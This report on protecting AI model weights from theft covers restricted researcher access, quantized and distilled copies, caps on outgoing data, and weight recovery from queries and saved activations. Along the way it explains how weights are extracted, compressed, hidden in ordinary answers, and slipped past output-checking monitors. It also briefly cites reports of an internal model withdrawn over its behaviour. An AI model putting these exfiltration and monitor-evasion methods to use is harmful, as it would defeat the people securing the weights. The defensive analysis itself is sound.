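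**Approved queries.** Researchers choose from a set list of operations and never submit code. They might ask for the model's answer to a prompt, the probability of each word, or the effect of switching off part of a layer. Fine-tuning can work this way too, and some AI companies already let customers upload training data and use the resulting model without receiving its weights. But researchers who are allowed to fine-tune could make a helpful-only model, so the laboratory should check the training data and give every fine-tuned model a strict label until someone has tested it.

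Researchers can extract weights if they are allowed enough queries. If a query returns the product of a weight matrix W and any vector x the researcher chooses, 16,384 suitable inputs reveal every number in a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. Each answer is only 32 KB, but together they total about 537 MB, the size of the matrix at 16 bits per number. The limit on total releases for each model should therefore count queries as well as job reports. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface, for less than $20.

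Researchers can work freely on a stand-in, a smaller model with the same architecture and software, and test only the final version of an experiment on the protected model. The SL5 draft allows lower-risk models outside the weight enclave, where AI systems may also run research code that has not passed the full human review, provided it runs on a confined machine. A stand-in is good for finding programming errors and comparing methods, but less useful for studying a skill that only the large model has or a fault that appears only when thousands of GPUs work together. The laboratory should train the stand-in on ordinary data or use a public model, because one distilled from the protected model might itself need protection.

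The access researchers need depends on their work. Testing a helpful-only model mostly means sending prompts and reading answers, so approved queries are enough. The weights of these models are therefore among the easiest to keep from researchers, though they are the most dangerous. Testers can do worst-case training through submitted jobs, because they supply the data and need only the scores. Research on a model's inner workings is harder to support in these ways because its methods change often and it can produce large activation files.

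Engineers repairing a stalled training run have the strongest case for notebook access. A laboratory aiming for SL3 could allow short sessions on an isolated network while a second person watches. A laboratory following the SL5 draft would have to prepare diagnostic programs and have them signed before anything breaks.

### The dispute over research speed

In a post that The Indian Express quoted in November, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competing AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". DePue was describing the leaders' priorities and may not share them.

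Restricting access may also delay the discovery of a dangerous fault, because safety researchers use the same notebooks as everyone else. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Slow procedures can undermine security, because a researcher who waits a day for every result has a strong reason to make an unlisted copy and work on that.

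The case for restricting access starts with the number of people who could misuse it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says that an insider could use a model to help send its own weights to a foreign government, or remove its safeguards and direct it to launch a cyberattack. The Indian Express describes two recent insider cases. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Neither case involved stolen weights, and the second has produced only charges so far, but they show that a laboratory can't assume everyone it hires can be trusted with everything.

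There is little public information about how much restrictions slow research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was imposing strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", but did not quantify the slowdown. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had withdrawn another popular internal model for testing "at expense to internal acceleration", though it did so because of the model's behaviour, not the risk of theft. On the engineering effort, The Indian Express cites a single unnamed source who said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

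Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of a rival and would lose the whole lead if the rival stole its weights. If restricting researchers' access to weights slows research by 10 percent for six months, the laboratory loses about 18 days of progress. The restrictions are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of theft during that time by more than 10 percentage points. Whether leaders accept them will therefore depend on how likely they think theft is, and in particular whether they expect a state to attempt it. This rough calculation leaves out the harm to other people if a thief uses a helpful-only model to attack them, which a laboratory in a race has little commercial reason to include.

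## Quantized and distilled copies, and limits on outgoing data

Laboratories quantize and distil models to serve them more cheaply, but the smaller files are quicker to steal. A stolen copy's value to a thief depends on how much of the original model's ability it keeps.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 different values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store weights in four bits, engineers choose a scale for each small group of weights, divide each weight by the scale and round the result. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole number by its group's scale to recover an approximate weight.

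The table shows this for a group of four weights. At 4 bits, a scale of 0.06 turns the largest weight into 7. At 2 bits, the only integers available are −2 to 1, so the scale has to be 0.42.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored from 4 bits | Stored at 2 bits | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| −0.17 | −3 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
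| −0.31 | −5 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.42 |

With inputs of 2, −1, 1 and −1, the original weights give an output of 1.40, the 4-bit weights 1.38 and the 2-bit weights 1.26. A real layer adds up thousands of such products, and many of the errors cancel. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit copy of the invented 1-trillion-parameter model would take up about 0.56 TB.

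Eldar Kurtic and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to quantization in 2024, with more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters. Models in an 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy, those using 8-bit integers lost 1 to 3 percent, and those with 4-bit weights did about as well as the 8-bit integer versions. Some developers now train models to run at low precision. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already at about 4 bits, so the small file is the released model itself.

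Ordinary compression methods start to fail below 4 bits per weight. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading one, AQLM, on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model. The uncompressed model scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. At about 2 bits per weight it scored 50.7 percent, and at about 1 bit its score was no better than guessing.

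### The quantized Mistral model that leaked

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, in versions of roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. Users noticed that its answers were much like those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly".

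The model had 70 billion parameters, so its weights would have filled about 140 GB at 16 bits, but the largest leaked file was about 50 GB. No full-precision copy is publicly known, but other users were able to fine-tune the model without one. They soon converted the 50 GB file back to a 16-bit format, which did not restore the lost precision but let them load the model into standard training tools.

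The customer already had the file, so the leak didn't require a break-in at Mistral. Once strangers had downloaded it, Mistral had no practical way to recall it. On the model's Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the poster might consider giving attribution. Mistral could respond this mildly because the model was old.

### What a distilled model keeps

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The student can learn from the teacher's answers alone, but inside a laboratory it can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90 percent and Sydney at 8 percent. A student trained on those probabilities learns the answer and how plausible the common mistake is, while one trained on the text gets only "Canberra".

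The Chinese company DeepSeek trained existing small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with its reasoning model R1, and published the results in January 2025. The scores below are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and a difficult subset of GPQA, a science test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
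| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student in the table is about a twentieth of R1's size but reached nine tenths of its mathematics score. Some of that ability came from the small model DeepSeek started with, and the tests are narrow. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

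A distilled model might keep most of its teacher's hacking skill, and an average score over many subjects could hide that. Testers therefore need to score each dangerous skill separately.

### Keeping every copy in one zone

Encrypting every copy requires an accurate inventory, a key policy for each kind of file and a review of every program that opens the files. A laboratory can instead keep all the copies in one zone and cap how much data can leave it. This egress limit also covers unlisted files and unreviewed programs, as long as it applies to every connection out of the zone.

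The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 10 megabytes per second (MB/s), a 2 TB file takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The table compares that rate with a much lower one, chosen so that the 4-bit copy would take a year.

| File | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 16 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training state | 14 TB | 16 days | 28 years |
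| Final model, 16 bits | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 4 years |
| Quantized copy, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 14 hours | 1 year |
| Distilled model | 15 GB | 25 minutes | 11 days |
| Adapter set | 4 GB | 7 minutes | 3 days |

At the lower rate of 16 KB/s, a state that wanted the large model would probably look for another way to get it. But the distilled model could be copied out in 11 days at that rate. To stretch that to a year, the laboratory would have to cut the limit to about 480 bytes per second. If a token takes up about 4 bytes as text, that is 120 tokens per second for everyone outside the zone combined, compared with about 4,000 at 16 KB/s.

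Neither limit would suit a popular public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that hundreds of gigabytes a day often pass in and out of an inference provider's data centres. The 10 MB/s limit allows 864 GB a day, which is in the same range but too high to delay a thief for long.

Anthropic introduced egress controls, which limit outgoing data, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and called them preliminary. It argued that a model's combined weights are so large that stealing them should produce unusual traffic, which security systems can notice and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. Setting the limits also required staff to find out what data was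 leaving those systems and why, which helped them detect and respond to other problems.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It calls for hardware to enforce the cap on each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft and every other defence fails. It gives no number, leaving each organisation to set its own cap based on the size of its models and how long it wants a theft to take. To stay under the cap, the draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or combining many results into one. This approach is more realistic for the draft's isolated network, which has no public service, than for a company with millions of customers.

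The draft's assumption that protected models are much larger than the outputs leaving the enclave is false for the 15 GB distilled model. An organisation serving 4,000 tokens per second from an enclave would send out 15 GB every 11 days. A sensible approach is to rely on the cap on outgoing data for terabyte-sized files that many research programs have to read, and on encryption with attested key release for anything that would fit on a memory stick.

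A cap also has to apply to the model as a whole. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A limit on each server would hardly slow this theft. Similarly, if two enclaves held the same model and each had its own 16 KB/s limit, a thief could take half the weights from each and finish in half the time. A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

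### How far a thief could compress a model

A thief can compress a model further than a service can, because the thief's copy doesn't have to run quickly and can be repaired later. Brown and colleagues examined how large this advantage is. Their method replaces groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical patterns. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the list and trains the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

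They tested it on two public models and compared it with AQLM.

| Model and uncompressed MMLU score | Bits per weight | Brown and colleagues' method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5%) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5%) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

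At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. To check that the repair training wasn't supplying the knowledge, Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, which scored no better than guessing.

The paper describes this result as 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 1.15 bits per weight, the invented model would shrink from 2 TB to about 144 GB, which would take four hours to send out at 10 MB/s. RAND's advice to assume 4 bits per weight may therefore underestimate how far an attacker could compress the weights.

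The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less alarming. At 1.52 bits it lost 22 points on MMLU, about half of its lead over random guessing, and at 3 bits the new method did no better than AQLM. The 7-billion-parameter model received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, which may explain the difference. MMLU consists of short questions, and a damaged model could do well on them but fail at long programming tasks.

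The paper's figure of 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B rests on weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues found that the restored weights differed little from the originals at 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not run full capability tests on that model. If the figure held for a frontier model, a 2 TB model would shrink to 12.5 GB and be as easy to steal as a distilled one. Their measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress, so someone should test this directly before a laboratory relies on a cap on outgoing data for years.

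Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the thief controlled an inference server and hid the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. The number of days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and a share of one tenth. On those figures the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days. Compressed 32-fold, it would take 188. If each account also received one image a day, the times would fall to 118 days and about 4.

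The thief's chance of success depends just as much on detection. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of discovery each day, which gives the 188-day theft an 83 percent chance of success. If the daily chance of discovery is 1 percent, the chance of success falls to 15 percent. Their model keeps the daily chance constant however hard the thief works, and they think at most 200,000 fake accounts could escape notice. The estimate is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting a theft.

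They tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Training the model to resist compression.** This made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly, so a four-hour theft might take 15 or 20 minutes longer.
- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The server rearranges the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement and recover one layer cheaply, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
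- **Watermarking.** The laboratory hides a short code in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. Computing one took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the full code survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is effective and takes few resources, but it only helps after a theft. Investigators could use it to identify which data centre or customer a leaked copy came from, as Mistral may have done with the watermark in the Miqu file. Brown and colleagues tested it on one layer, and not against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

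### Checking the answers that leave

A laboratory with a public service has to send answers to users, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to check those answers for hidden data. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and then picks one at random. On a computer, these random picks are determined by a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have produced.

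To hide data in its output, a compromised server has to choose some tokens that the model would not have chosen. A second server, kept apart from the first, repeats the calculation and flags those tokens. The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change a token even when neither server is compromised. A thief can still hide data among these mismatches, but the method limits how much.

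In tests on public models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, the best published result was for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for hidden data, slowing theft more than 200-fold. At about 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's stated false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another, which would make a large difference to the staff of a busy service.

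The 200-day estimate is for stealing the full terabyte at 5 GB a day, which is half a percent of 1,000 GB. If the terabyte is a 16-bit model, rounding its weights to 4 bits would reduce the time to 50 days. Compressing them to 1.15 bits would reduce it to about 14 days, if that worked on so large a model. A 15 GB distilled model would take three days.

The checking server must be out of the thief's reach, and it needs its own copy of the model, which is one more file to protect. Rerunning a finished answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the server can process the tokens together. The check doesn't help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. It also covers only ordinary model output. Training logs and researchers' results have no expected token to compare with, so they still need the narrow release program.

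### Copies on other companies' machines

An egress limit works only where the laboratory has control, and many laboratories rent GPUs from cloud companies, in buildings and on cables that someone else owns. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a software defence for this case. Serving software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches of GPU memory, layer after layer, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters small pages of weights across the memory and moves them from time to time. It also fills idle capacity on the link between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic.

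The team rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected Llama model from a copy of the GPU's memory in about eight hours. When CloakLM protected the model, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM did not slow the model's responses.

The weights stay unencrypted, however. Each 2 MB page still holds about a million readable 16-bit numbers, and only their order is secret. Jain and colleagues aim for "cost imposition, not secrecy", meaning that rebuilding a model should cost more than training an equivalent one. Their eight-hour test of one reassembly method can't establish that this would hold against an intelligence service with months to work on it. The researchers tested models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, and simulated an attack on the CPU–GPU link in software because they lacked the equipment for a real one.

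The CloakLM paper presents its technique as a complement to confidential computing, which on current GPUs controls access to the memory but does not encrypt its contents. The paper also argues that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times, although Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller slowdown on B200s. CloakLM is therefore most useful on older or mixed hardware without confidential computing.

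CloakLM would not have helped Mistral, because it requires the host computer, including its operating system and drivers, to be trustworthy, and a customer who runs the model on its own servers controls all of those. Attested key release can keep the weights from the customer's ordinary administrators, but the customer also physically possesses the machines, which makes attacks such as TEE.fail possible. A laboratory can give each customer a differently watermarked copy and install only models it could tolerate losing. For more dangerous models, it is safer to keep the weights and let the customer send requests over the network.

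### Distillation through a public service

Customers can still train another model on the model's answers. Encrypting the laboratory's files does not prevent this. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent it either, because the answers take up little space and the service is supposed to send them. Five billion tokens of text come to about 20 GB, slightly more than the hypothetical distilled model.

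In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their origin. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware.

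At least one detail in the advisory is hard to reconcile with public release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

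How much such a campaign achieves is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a model can appear to match another on published tests without having the same abilities. Even a partial copy may be a safety problem. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student can learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards, and that harmless answers about programming and defensive security may also teach it skills useful for attacks. A filter that blocks only dangerous answers would let those harmless answers through.

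Providers can look for accounts that don't behave like human users. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once. The agencies advise checking customers' identities more strictly and sharing information between companies, since one campaign may be spread over several providers. They also suggest giving suspected accounts less useful answers or quietly switching them to a weaker model. Either measure would make the collected data less useful, but an honest company with heavy automated use could show the same signs and would then get worse answers without knowing why.

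**Reusable reasoning traces.** Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers usually hide these steps, partly because they show abandoned approaches and corrections, which makes them better training material than the answer alone. To avoid storing the steps, a provider may send them to the customer in an encrypted form that the provider's systems can read but the customer can't. The customer's software then returns them with the next request.

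In an August 2026 paper, researchers showed that this arrangement had a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out as readable text. The encryption held, but the companies had let too many models decrypt the reasoning, much as a weak key policy lets the wrong program decrypt a checkpoint. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had already logged 16,000 similar extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

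OpenAI then stopped other models from reading the blocks, but overlooked a second way to recover the reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint found it in August and published its findings on 26 October. OpenAI's service can compress a long conversation into an encrypted summary. Xint got GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning into such a summary, then recovered it through older models. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training a model on the recovered reasoning.

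Both companies have since reported progress. In OpenAI's internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0 percent of attempts with its original safeguards, and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2 percent with the new ones. Anthropic said in October that its measures had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90 to 99 percent, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic's would leave out any campaign it didn't detect. The same article cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for models they released in October, the month after OpenAI began rolling Astra out to customers.

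## Saved activations, caches and crash dumps

Laboratories also save activations, a model's intermediate values, and a thief can sometimes calculate weights from them.

### What people save, and how much

When researchers record a model's activations, they save a vector (a list of numbers) for every token at each point they record. If the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model uses vectors of 16,384 numbers, each vector takes up 32 KB at 16 bits per number, about 8,000 times as much as the token's text.

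Interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings, probably save the most activations. They look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas, such as online scams. Engineers save activations to find the layer where a calculation first goes wrong. Monitoring teams use them to train small classifiers that detect dangerous requests. In distillation, a student model can learn from its teacher's activations as well as its answers.

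*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on activations from Gemma, its family of public models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. The team saved about 22 PB of activations for the training. Recording 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 110 TB, while that model's weights fill only about 18 GB at 16 bits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, reports about 110 PB of stored data in total, though this may include more than activations.

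Lieberum's team ran shared servers that read saved activations from disk and passed them to many training jobs at once. Gemma's weights are public, so this exposed nothing secret. If a laboratory did the same with a protected model, every server and job would have plaintext access to the model's activations.

### How a recording can reveal weights

Most of a model's weights are in matrices. A layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W to get an output vector y. For many tokens at once, this is

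Y = WX

where the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs. The model uses W and X to calculate Y. Someone with enough recorded inputs and outputs can use X and Y to calculate W.

Suppose W is a 2 by 2 matrix with unknown weights a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. A recording contains two tokens.

| Token | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (4, 5) |
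| Second | (3, 1) | (7, 0) |

The first number in each output comes from the top row, so a + 2b = 4 and 3a + b = 7, which gives a = 2 and b = 1. The second numbers give c + 2d = 5 and 3c + d = 0, so c = −1 and d = 3. The thief now has the whole matrix without running the model or knowing what text it was processing.

As with approved queries, a thief needs 16,384 independent inputs to recover a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, meaning that none is a combination of the others. About 12,000 words of English would supply them if every token added a new direction. The inputs and outputs each take 537 MB at 16 bits, or about 1.07 GB together. The invented model would have about 3,700 matrices of this size, so recordings for all of them would take about 4 TB, or less where several matrices share an input. In a mixture of experts, many matrices process only some of the tokens, so the thief would need a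 longer text.

These activation recordings are about twice the size of the weights they reveal, so they don't help a thief get around an egress limit. They are a risk because a laboratory may restrict access to its weights but leave activation files in ordinary research storage, where more people can read them.

Unlike the example, real recordings contain rounding errors, which matter most when the inputs are nearly alike. If the recording showed 7.1 instead of 7, the thief would get a = 2.04 and b = 0.98, which are close to the true values. But if the second input were (1, 2.1), almost the same as the first, the first number of its output should be 4.1. If the recording rounded that to 4, the thief would get a = 4 and b = 0. Recording more tokens helps the thief, who can then use regression to find the matrix that best fits them all. Rounding to 16 bits is weak protection by itself. In *Stealing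 Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did a related calculation on public models running at 16 bits and recovered weights with errors hundreds of times smaller than those of random weights.

The inputs may also vary too little. An input of (2, 4) would give an output of (8, 10), which adds nothing to what the thief learned from (1, 2). Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, effectively uses only 757 dimensions. A recording can't show what a matrix does to directions missing from the recorded inputs, but that hardly matters to a thief if ordinary text never uses those directions. A recording made only from customer-service chats would leave larger gaps, and the rebuilt model might then fail on other subjects.

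The biggest obstacle for a thief is a recording that omits the values between nonlinear steps. Models apply nonlinear functions between many of their matrices, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. If a file contains only the values before one matrix and after the next, the simple equations no longer work. The thief would have to train a network to imitate the whole block, which takes more data and gives an approximate result.

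Some interpretability researchers train such imitations deliberately. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. A transcoder learns to take the input to a layer's MLP (a block of matrices with a nonlinear step between them) and approximate its output. The training files therefore contain matched inputs and outputs, and the finished transcoders are rough copies of part of the model. A laboratory that makes transcoders for a protected model should list both the training files and the transcoders in its inventory.

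A complete record of a model's intermediate values can reveal a lot about its weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a system in which a server does matrix calculations on encrypted genetic data, while the data's owner decrypts the results and calculates the nonlinear steps. The owner therefore sees every intermediate value at those steps, which Galanopoulos and colleagues say reduces extracting the model to "inexpensive per-segment regression". They list this as a limitation of their protocol, which protects the genetic data but not the weights. They used a public model with about 100 million parameters.

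In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, using values passed between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an ordinary GPU. They did not test activations recorded during ordinary research, so it is unclear how much of a frontier model a thief could rebuild from those.

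### The final layer and users' text

A model's outputs can reveal some of its weights even to someone without access to its activations. The model's last matrix turns an internal vector into a list of scores, one for each token in a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 tokens. Because the vector is much shorter than the list, the lists for different inputs can't all be linearly independent. If the vector has 2,048 numbers, then once someone has collected 2,048 independent lists, every other list is a weighted sum of those.

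The query attack by Carlini and colleagues used this fact to recover the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. The number of independent lists gave the length of the vectors, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Factoring the collected scores then gave the last matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so the team used a feature that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. They also found the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

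Research on recovering deeper layers from outputs alone is less advanced. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses attention weights in a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications. Recorded activations make the problem much easier because they split the model into pieces that can be recovered separately.

A laboratory could recreate the 2024 leak in its own distillation files. If engineers save the teacher's full list of scores for more than 16,384 varied tokens, anyone who can read the file can recover the teacher's last matrix in the same way. Saving only the 20 highest scores per token would prevent this, since 20 numbers are too few to determine a vector of 16,384 numbers, but the student would lose what it could have learned from the less likely tokens.

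Activations can also reveal the text a model was processing. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies systems in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the activations to a server. The server's operator can try to recover the text by adjusting a guessed input until it produces the same activations. The paper cites a proof that different texts almost surely produce different activations. Recovering the text may still be difficult in practice. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reconstruction became much less successful at deeper layers.

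The attack in *What Does the Server See?* requires the model's weights, which many of a laboratory's own programs can use. A laboratory that records activations from customers' conversations should therefore protect them as carefully as the conversations. Deleting the text but keeping the activations may leave the conversation recoverable.

### Limiting what researchers record

Encrypting outputs by default covers activation files too, which should carry the same label as the model that produced them. The laboratory can also limit what researchers record and how long they keep it, but each limit makes some research harder.

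**Aggregating inside the enclave.** The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues suggests placing systems that need large amounts of data inside the weight enclave, so that the data never has to cross the boundary. Researchers could train an autoencoder there and receive only summaries, such as how often each pattern appears. However, they couldn't examine individual vectors, which might reveal patterns the summaries weren't designed to capture.

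**Recording one point in the model.** An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs vectors from only one point, with no matching outputs, so its training file doesn't contain the pairs in the worked example. Limiting recordings to one point would rule out transcoders and research that follows a calculation through several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained some tools on four layers together and, for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, others on every layer. The limit also has to apply across all recordings of the same text, because someone could match the vectors in two files. Shuffling each file in a different order makes matching harder, though a thief might still pair vectors that look alike.

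**Recording fewer tokens.** A recording of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 equations for the 16,384 unknowns in each row, which leaves most of the matrix undetermined. That is enough tokens to debug a typical prompt. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 150,000 vectors to calibrate and evaluate already trained autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. A limit strict enough to prevent recovery would therefore stop researchers from developing autoencoders.

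**Deleting on a schedule.** Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep them, especially if they want to retrain an autoencoder with different settings. A laboratory could delete each recording 30 days after its last use but keep the text and model version needed to regenerate it. For the invented model, 8 billion tokens take up about 32 GB as text and 262 TB as vectors from one point in the model.

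Researchers can also avoid saving activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated activations while the autoencoders trained on them, using a single GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the model has to generate the same activations again when researchers train several autoencoders of different sizes on the same point in it. With a protected model, the training would also have to run inside the protected zone.

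Monitoring needs even less storage. A classifier can read each vector as the model runs, output one score and discard the vector. The monitoring team could then test a new classifier on past traffic only if it had kept the conversations and could rerun them.

### Files that nobody meant to create

Serving and debugging software automatically creates files similar to the activations that researchers choose to record. A model's attention cache stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for each token in each layer, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. If the invented model had 100 layers and each key and each value had 1,024 numbers, the cache would take about 0.4 MB per token, or 4 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Services may move caches from the GPU to main memory or disk while a user is away.

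The cache doesn't determine the weights by itself because it contains the outputs of some matrices without their inputs. Similarly, knowing that two numbers multiply to 6 doesn't tell you either number. Exposure of the user's text is the greater risk. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a set of privacy tests for models split between machines, lists leftover GPU memory as a possible source of leaks. The laboratory should clear that memory before another job uses the GPU.

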